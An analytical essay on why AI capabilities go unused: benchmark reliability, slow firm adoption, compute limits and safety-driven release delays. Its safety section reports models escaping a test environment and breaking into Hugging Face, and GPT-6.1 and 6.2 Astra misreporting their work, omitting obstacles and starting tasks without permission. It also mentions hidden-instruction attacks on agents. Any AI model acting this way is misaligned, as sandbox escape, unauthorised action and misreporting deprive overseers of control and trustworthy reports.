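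In tests of 14 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. These models were older than today's leading ones, but newer results also show why the distinction between capability and reliability matters. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial and data analysis test correctly on all five attempts.

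This result is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere between 62.5% and 91%. The average would be 62.5% if Astra always got the same questions right and always failed the rest, and 91% if it had an equal chance of getting each question right. A buyer could not tell from an ordinary accuracy score which of these was closer to the truth.

### Tests of tasks and tests of whole jobs

In January, OpenAI reported that models matched experts on about 70% of tasks in GDPval, a benchmark that gives models a clear brief and the files they need. OpenAI has since written a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2.

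The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compare the agent's finished work with that of a paid professional, and count a project as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The newer models also used stronger scaffolds, so better models do not account for the whole increase.

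GDPval's 70% and the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% come from different models, and the Remote Labor Index has many 3D, video and audio projects, which are a particular weakness of models trained mostly on text and code. The gap therefore doesn't show that GDPval exaggerates ability by a factor of four or five. Project length could also account for much of it. If a project had five parts and an agent did each part well 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 17% of its projects would have every part done well.

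Scoring rules make a similar difference in tests of computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, one such benchmark, in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

The meaning of such a percentage depends on how the test treats unfinished work. If an agent correctly updates nine of ten customer records, partial scoring might give it 90%, while full scoring gives it zero. Partial scores are better for tracking progress, because they rise as agents get further through a task. Full scores are a better guide to how many tasks someone can hand over, unless the tenth record is quick to fix and the agent's output identifies it as the one missed. Some legal tests are stricter still. IBTimes UK describes one where a single invented citation reduces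 the main score for a piece of work to zero.

Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which top Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch is a small research institute, so the result is better evidence about research and analysis than about routine office work. But its staff study AI models for a living, so their not knowing how to use the models is unlikely to explain the result.

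### Inside the companies that make the models

AI developers have skilled users, early access and a strong interest in making agents work. They face fewer obstacles to adoption than almost anyone else, so when agents fail at these companies, that is unusually good evidence that the models lack the necessary abilities.

iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from a Russian technology site, summarises OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of models but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved,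 so the increase does not measure the models alone.

Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He finds that extrapolating METR's trend to models as capable as those the companies were using gives task lengths that are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

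Part of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR's figures reflect how long a skilled programmer takes, but someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, a gap of three to four times remains. Naam's title goes too far, since METR's charts can be right about METR's tasks. But his figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can delegate.

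OpenAI's researchers still value these agents highly. By mid-October, more than two thirds were running at least four at once, and the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

A simple calculation shows how an agent that fails half the time can be worth so much. Let T be the time a person would need for a task, c the time needed to brief the agent and check its work, and p its chance of success. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, the expected time with an agent is

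c + (1 − p) × T

so using the agent saves time whenever c is less than p × T. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, it pays if briefing and checking take less than about 83 minutes. This assumes that the person catches every failure. Where checking takes almost as long as doing the work, or a missed error is very costly, the same agent is useless. A better model would help in both cases, but in the first, people may also be able to gain a lot from the model they have.

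### Developers who felt faster than they were

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what today's agents can do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data that METR collected on developers' speed. Developers who had taken part in the original trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, although both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the study or held back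 the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

Workers' sense of how much AI speeds them up remains a poor measure of the actual gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's later study of Anthropic. Staff there estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR itself estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The polls and this estimate are not directly comparable, because a researcher can work much faster on some tasks without speeding up the whole company. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for people.

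### Patel's argument from hiring

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks that people blame slow diffusion for what is really a lack of ability in the models. Hiring people is difficult, he notes, because employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive. Yet companies hire people all the time and, by his estimate, pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages.

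AI workers with human abilities should be much easier to bring in than people. They could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what they learned with other copies. A firm that found a good one could copy it as often as it liked. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost immediately, and that an AI with human-level abilities could do whatever they do. Such workers would be worth trillions of dollars a year to firms, which spend far less than that on AI. Patel therefore concludes that the models are much less capable than human workers.

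Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. He tells a story about a biologist who had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the point, because people are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their work, which varies between laboratories and from day to day.

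His own experience is similar. He has spent years trying to build AI tools for jobs such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, which involve only text and should suit language models well. He says models might do these jobs at a seven out of ten level, but he still hires people because he cannot coach a model to improve over months as he would an employee.

Patel also sees evidence in AI companies' spending. They pay for huge numbers of practice tasks that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which he argues would be largely pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, but says most jobs also need skills specific to one company.

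### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered this argument in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that models' capabilities and their spread through the economy are both growing fast and exponentially, with the spread somewhat behind. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

His best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any developer can set it up easily, but individual programmers and start-ups adopt it many months before large enterprises do. In a large company, lawyers have to approve it, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Senior managers have to understand why they should spend perhaps $50 million on it, then explain to their staff how 3,000 developers will start using it. All of these customers can buy the same model, so limits on its abilities cannot easily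 explain why large enterprises adopt it so much later.

Amodei said that Anthropic was not trying to use practice tasks to teach models every skill separately. Early language models generalised poorly when trained on narrow collections of text and much better when trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects generalisation to improve in the same way as developers broaden the tasks used in reinforcement learning. He also thinks that models can learn a lot from material placed in their context, the text they can take into account at once, and that this might be enough for most of the economic gains even without on-the-job learning.

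But Amodei also blamed limits in the models themselves. Patel asked him when a model could replace a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes. Amodei said it would need to be very good at using a computer, and called this one of the things "actually blocking deployment". Scores on the original OSWorld test had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in little over a year, but he thought computer use still had to become more reliable. He also said he did not believe existing models were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Patel defines as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

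### How well the two arguments hold up

Patel's argument gives a convincing reason to think that today's models are not equivalent to human workers. If a model could do whatever an employee does, the delays of many months that Amodei describes could not explain why firms spend so little on AI compared with wages. But Amodei agrees that models can't do this, so he and Patel disagree less on this point than they seem to.

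Models can have a lot of unused value even when demand for them as replacement workers is weak. A new employee fills a position that the firm already knows how to manage. A model that can do 60% of the job doesn't fit that position, so someone has to divide the work differently, connect the model to the right data and decide who checks the results. That takes time, even when the eventual gains are large.

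Patel's difficulty with transcripts is harder for Amodei to explain, because Patel has no legal department to wait for, knows a lot about AI and wants the tools to work. Amodei replied that coding agents don't learn on the job either, yet programmers rarely complain about it. Patel suggested that programmers rarely complain because a codebase acts as an external memory, which most other jobs don't have.

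This may be the crux of their disagreement. Amodei took Patel's point to mean that a model can get from its context what a new programmer might need six months to learn. If other firms could write down their preferences, past decisions and reasons in the same way, much of the missing ability would be due to missing records, which firms could supply to existing models. If the important knowledge is too tacit to write down, or people discover it only by making mistakes and getting feedback, better records will not be enough. A video editor's work probably involves both kinds of knowledge. An archive of old edits and comments would help a model, but Patel may not know why he prefers one clip until he sees the alternatives.

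Coding has other advantages, too. Automatic tests can check much of the work, AI companies have trained models on it intensively, and mistakes are usually easy to undo. Programmers are also comfortable with new software, and many can start using an agent without asking anyone. Rapid adoption in coding shows that firms can move quickly when a model is useful. But coding combines strong models with unusually low barriers, so slow adoption elsewhere may come from higher barriers rather than missing ability.

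OpenAI's results separate these factors a little. Its researchers face low barriers to using AI in all of their work, yet success rates ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the task. Access and willingness therefore cannot explain most of that difference. Better instructions or tools might explain some of it, but the models' abilities probably explain more.

Revenue growth has also weakened Patel's argument somewhat. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for models with human abilities. Measured against $50 trillion, that implies revenue of $5 billion, but by Amodei's account Anthropic alone had already reached $9–10 billion in 2025. A source told Reuters (August 2026, "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says") that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about 0.13% of $50 trillion, so it is not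 evidence that models have become general replacements for workers. But Patel had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after they made significant progress on learning from experience. If they reach that level without such progress, the missing ability will have limited the value of AI less than he expected.

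## Models held back by safety limits and scarce computing power

Some abilities stay unused even when people know what they would do with them. The developer may think a model is too risky to release, or may lack the computing power to serve everyone who would pay for it.

### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life, with a safety review before each move to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. The second stage is internal deployment, to employees, and the third is external deployment, to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring at first, when it knows least about how the model behaves. Later it relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls built into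 the product.

Problems in the research stage can halt training. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists this breach and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking among the reasons for the company's greater caution in August. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release.

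On 20 September another model in training reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had AI agents attack its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The models now practise on a stored copy of the web. Anthropic announced in August that it had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

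GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of unused ability than these pauses, which delayed better models but did not leave finished ones unused. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but canceled the release in late September. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language article based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the model wrote better than its predecessors and needed less help with long tasks, but misreported what it had done more often and sometimes began work without permission. OpenAI plans to train later models from the same base, so the ability is not lost.

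OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it is at least as capable as 6.1, users waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned. Some problems remained after the wait. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Selected customers first

Developers have a reason to give defenders early access to a model that is good at hacking, because the skill that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find and repair them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that no date had been set for general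 release. Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not yet to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

GPT-6 Astra also went to a limited number of organisations first, with paying subscribers due to follow within days. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability. The public version can be used for most purposes but refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Стандарт reports that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists looser limits through its Daybreak programme.

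For most firms, these delays were too short to matter much. A large company that needs many months to approve a coding agent loses little if the next model arrives seven weeks late. The restrictions on hacking functions matter more because they have lasted longer and affect people who are ready to use those functions. They became stricter with GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards may hinder some research into software flaws.

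### The government's part

Accounts differ on how far the US government decides who gets a new model. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also says the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases by private companies.

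Outsiders cannot easily check which account is more accurate. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would leave out cheaper open models. A closed model might then wait for a review while an open-weight model of similar ability came out without one.

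The US government has little capacity of its own to test models. The federal testing centre has a yearly budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. At least formally, the developers still decide when to release a model.

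### How long a held-back ability stays scarce

A restriction by one developer matters less once someone else offers the same ability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag is measured from a closed model's release, so it excludes any time the developer spent using the model internally. If a developer keeps a model to itself for two months and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after release, the ability is scarce for six months.

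Keeping a model private may also slow rival developers, because they cannot train their own models on its output, a method called distillation. But they may already be working on the same methods as its developer, in which case they could release an open-weight model before the private one comes out.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether cheap models will catch up in the long run. They compare a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so both have more effective compute each year. If they start at C₀ and grow by factors of b and a per year, with b larger than a, the gap in performance after t years is

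P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

where P is a measure of performance that never falls as compute grows. If P has a maximum, as a percentage score does, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the same ceiling. If P has no maximum, the gap disappears only when performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of its logarithm, for reasonably smooth measures). Time horizons grow faster than that, so on this measure the frontier developer keeps its lead.

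Whether two models seem to converge therefore depends on what they are used for. If a cheap model gets 99% of steps right and a frontier model 99.9%, the gap hardly matters for short tasks that a person checks anyway, but matters a great deal on long tasks, where small errors add up. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so closing such a gap can be expensive.

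However, a particular held-back ability stays the same while cheap models improve. In this set-up, a developer on a fixed budget reaches the frontier's level of year t after a further delay of

t × (ln b ÷ ln a − 1)

years. If chips and algorithms multiply effective compute by 4 each year, and the frontier developer also triples its spending, then a is 4 and b is 12. The cheap developer reaches the frontier's first-year level about 9 months late and its second-year level about 19 months late. These growth rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. Every ability becomes cheap in the end, though each one takes longer than the last.

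A real lag of only four months suggests that open-weight developers do much more than wait for better chips. They may be raising their budgets, copying published methods or distilling closed models. They also seem to achieve a lot with little hardware. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity. He expects Anthropic to have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026.

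Four to six months is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a general improvement stays scarce. Individual skills are harder to predict, because the lag in hacking or biology could be much longer or shorter than the average across many tests. The lag could also grow if developers held models back for longer. Dylan Patel suggests that if AI speeds up AI research, a company might keep its best model six months ahead of anything it sells, which would make the total lag about ten months.

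### Why a finished model can still be in short supply

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. A large model fills the memory of many chips, and every extra conversation takes up more. Memory therefore limits how many people the chips can serve at once. The chips also need electricity and cooling.

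Manufacturers cannot expand the supply of chips quickly. Dylan Patel earlier estimated that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips requires about 61,000 wafers (discs of silicon) of processor chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. The most advanced of these require machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depend on mirrors from Germany's Carl Zeiss. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of the machines in 2030, and thinks the suppliers furthest up the chain have been slow to realise how much demand there is.

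Demand can grow much faster. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year. If these rates compound, usage triples in a quarter and planned capacity rises by a factor of about 1.8. A company that began the quarter with just enough capacity would end it with demand about 68% higher than it could serve:

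(80 ÷ 10)^(1/4) ≈ 1.68

In practice, developers can rent extra chips, raise prices or limit use, so much of the excess demand never appears in usage figures.

Prices discourage people from using models for low-value work. Argon launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a 95% discount on input that Google's servers have recently processed and stored. An agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $30 without the discount, or $12.90 if 90% of its input qualified. Scaffold design therefore affects how much work a customer can afford with the same model.

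Usage limits cut off heavy users whether or not their next task is valuable. Business Today's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Argon globally; Here’s what you should know* mentions new limits from 9 October on model access for users of Google's free and cheaper plans. More efficient models loosen such limits without new chips. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, so subscribers can do more before they reach their limit.

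### Research or customers

Developers also choose how much of their computing power to sell. Dylan Patel estimates that they have typically used about 50% for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for serving customers. If a company moved 10% of its total computing power from research to serving customers, its capacity to serve them would rise by 25%. Some of the shortage therefore results from developers' decision to prioritise work on future models.

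That decision is expensive. Dylan Patel says a megawatt of computing capacity usually costs $10–15 million, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Yet he expects developers to give customers a shrinking share of their computing power, because they think better models will be worth more than current sales. He believes the shift has already begun, since Anthropic adds more computing power every month while its monthly revenue gains have levelled off.

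This is weak evidence, because revenue growth could also level off due to competition, lower prices or the developers' decision to hold back their best models, which he also discusses. His figures are an analyst's estimates, and neither company publishes the split. But they suggest that safety limits and scarce chips can make each other worse. A company that cannot sell its best model earns less from each megawatt, so it can afford less new capacity. OpenAI also spent a vast amount of computing power on the agents that attacked its training systems, according to Business Standard.

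### Why these gaps can close suddenly

Adoption is usually gradual because thousands of organisations decide separately, but a release depends on one company, so many people can gain an ability on the same day. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Two weeks earlier, only a small group of testers and partners had access. A firm whose software already worked with several models could start using the new model almost at once.

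New capacity can have the same effect when customers are already waiting. Companies usually sign contracts for computing power well before anyone builds it, but Dylan Patel says SpaceX had finished capacity available and sold it to Anthropic at a high price. He also estimates new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so a new data centre can add far more capacity than an older one using the same amount of power.

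An open-weight release can end a restriction without the original developer's consent. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and any company with suitable chips can sell access. Dylan Patel says selling access to Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, is already profitable.

The effect on output will usually be slower. A new release or data centre changes nothing at first for a hospital that has not yet approved last year's model. The added ability still goes unused, but now at the hospital instead of the developer. However, a software company that had been reaching its usage limit every afternoon could produce more in the first week.

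## Why firms adopt slowly and why faster tasks may not raise output

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent to settle small claims. The model is already on sale and has done well on a sample of old claims. The company's lawyers still have to decide whether software may refuse a claim, and who is liable if it refuses one wrongly. The security team wants to know what the agent might do if someone hid instructions in a scanned repair bill. Amodei described delays like these to Patel.

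The agent also needs the policy documents, the customer's history and access to the payment system. These may sit in separate databases, each with a manager who can refuse access. If staff then recheck every decision from scratch, the company pays for the agent and saves almost nothing. To save money, it has to reorganise the work. Managers must choose which claims to leave unchecked, move staff to the difficult ones, and drop targets that reward people for the number of claims they close. Someone must also sample the agent's decisions for errors, some of which are discovered only when customers complain months later.

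If a company spends two months on legal approval, then three on security, four on data access and six on reorganisation, the whole process takes 15 months. A better model might shorten the last two stages, because it would cope with messier data and need less checking, but it would not settle who is liable. The company could finish in six months with the model it already has if it ran all four stages at once. These durations are invented, but they illustrate how much of a delay can depend on management instead of the model.

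### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles like these will make AI's effects unfold over decades. In slides based on their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins when individuals learn to use the products and continues as organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does not by itself speed up the others.

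Their historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The bigger gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The motors were available long before most factories made that change.

In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if models keep improving quickly, so they did not count the disappointment over GPT-5 as evidence for their view. They also think the argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

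Slow adoption can also hold back the models. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If he is right, future models will be less capable partly because firms aren't making full use of current ones.

The main objection is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies, since people can start using it on computers they already own. But a technology can reach many people quickly and still change little of what they do. Narayanan himself cites a figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI, but says this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He converts this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people saved a quarter of the time they spent using it. The figures come from 2024, before coding agents were common, so current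 use is probably heavier.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide also contains an example that counts somewhat against their argument. Nearly a year after reasoning models were released, hardly anyone was using them. Then GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason, and use rose dramatically. This product change removed an obstacle that might otherwise have taken years of user training to overcome. But no similar change can rewrite liability law or reorganise a hospital, so a timescale of "decades" is more plausible for medicine and government than for software or marketing.

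### What the adoption surveys count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share that said yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031, though adoption often speeds up before it levels off.

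Even minimal use of AI counts under this question, so a shop that uses a chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its call centre around AI. Most firms are also small, so the figure is a poor guide to the share of workers or output that AI affects.

McKinsey, a consulting firm that also sells advice on AI, surveys larger companies about more advanced use. Its August report, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The new agents may not have paid off yet, or they may have produced gains that respondents could not trace to profit. Competition may also have passed some of the gains on to customers.

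### Costs first, output later

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a reason for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Official statistics count the hours staff spend on complementary investment, such as training and reorganisation, but mostly do not count the improved organisation as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, tracing a J.

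A hypothetical firm employs 100 people, who produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work for a year, and output falls to $9 million. Since the firm still employs 100 people, its measured productivity drops by 10%. If the redesign is worth $1.5 million in future gains, the firm has produced $10.5 million of value that year. The next year, all 100 people return to production and make $11 million of goods. Measured productivity rises by 22% from the previous year, although it is only 10% higher than at the start.

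The J-curve makes early statistics hard to interpret, because low measured productivity might mean either that firms are investing for a later gain or that the technology is not worth much to them. Anyone who expects a J-curve should say roughly when productivity will rise, because otherwise no disappointing result could count against the theory.

### When it makes sense to wait

A firm may have a good reason to wait for next year's model even if today's would already be useful. Let v be the gain from using today's model for a year, F the cost of setting it up, and r the share of that work that the firm would have to redo for next year's model. If the firm adopts now, it gains v but pays an extra rF when it switches. Ignoring interest, and assuming that it ends up in the same position either way, the firm should wait if

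rF > v

Suppose setting up an AI system costs a firm $10 million and a year's use is worth $3 million. If half the set-up work would need redoing, waiting a year saves $5 million and loses $3 million, so the firm should wait. If only a tenth would need redoing, waiting saves just $1 million, and the firm ends up $2 million worse off.

A firm can use next year's model whether it starts adopting AI now or waits a year, so the quality of that model doesn't affect the choice. The choice depends on how much of this year's work will still be useful with the new model. A firm can therefore start now on work that helps with any model, such as cleaning data and setting clear rules about who approves what. It can put off work specific to the current model, such as workarounds for its quirks, which may be useless a year later. Waiting is a bigger disadvantage if people learn mainly through use, because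 the firm then reaches next year with less experience than its competitors.

Some of the overhang therefore reflects reasonable choices by firms. If frequent new models force firms to redo a lot of work, faster progress could even slow adoption.

### When a better model gets less to do

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes another case in which firms might respond to better AI by using less of it. An agent usually needs broad access to a firm's data and systems to do valuable work. If an attacker takes control of it, that access makes the damage worse. Choi calls the result a deployment paradox and models it with a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. The firm's profit is

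(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the model's capability, μ is how ready the firm is to use AI, and λ is how severe a breach would be. The first two terms give the productivity gain, which levels off because wider deployment is harder to organise. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage it would do. When λθ is above 1, the firm does best to spend on security until α + d equals α√(λθ). Substituting this into the profit formula gives the most profitable level of deployment:

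α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

as long as the result is positive. A more capable model does more work, but also makes a breach more expensive. Deployment falls as capability rises whenever θ is below λ.

For a firm with μ = 5 and λ = 4, the best deployment is 3 at a capability of 1. It falls to 2 at a capability of 4, returns to 3 at 9 and reaches 6 at 16. If better internal controls cut λ from 4 to 1, the paradox disappears over this range, and raising capability from 1 to 4 increases deployment from 5 to 6.

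The result depends on the assumption that firms give more capable models more access, and that damage rises in proportion. Choi presents this as a condition for the model to apply, not as a fact about all AI. If a firm can limit each agent to the data and permissions its task requires, the paradox weakens or disappears. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. This suggests that many firms have weak controls, but does not show that they give better models more access.

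The formula also implies that a more capable model can lower a firm's profit. In the example, profit falls from 4.5 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, so the firm would do better to keep the weaker model. A real firm could often do that, or give the new model only the permissions the old one had. The paradox is most convincing where the valuable new uses require more access, such as letting an agent make payments instead of drafting them.

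### Amdahl's law

Even widespread use of AI can have a limited effect on output if it speeds up only part of the work. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the size of the gain. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share s of it k times faster. The rest still takes 1 − s, and the faster part takes s/k. The new total is (1 − s) + s/k, so the overall gain in speed is

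1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/k]

If AI makes 30% of a job three times faster, the job takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the original time, so the worker can do 1.25 times as much. Even if AI did that 30% instantly, the worker could do only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much.

Using AI for more of the job often helps more than speeding up the tasks it already does. A threefold speed-up on 60% of the work makes the whole job 1.67 times as fast, which is a larger gain than infinite speed on 30% of the work. Sometimes extending AI to other tasks requires a more capable model. In other cases the current model could do them, but the firm has not given it the necessary data or permission.

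The law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. The gain is larger than it predicts if a faster step lets people skip another one, and smaller if the faster step creates extra checking.

### More code, but how much more software?

Software is a good place to test this because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding it to the product.

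The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output hardly changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, which supports the point about learning through practice.

Because some of the increase could have had other causes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. They did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller average gains from adoption. More productive developers may also use AI more, so the effect of accumulated use is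 particularly uncertain.

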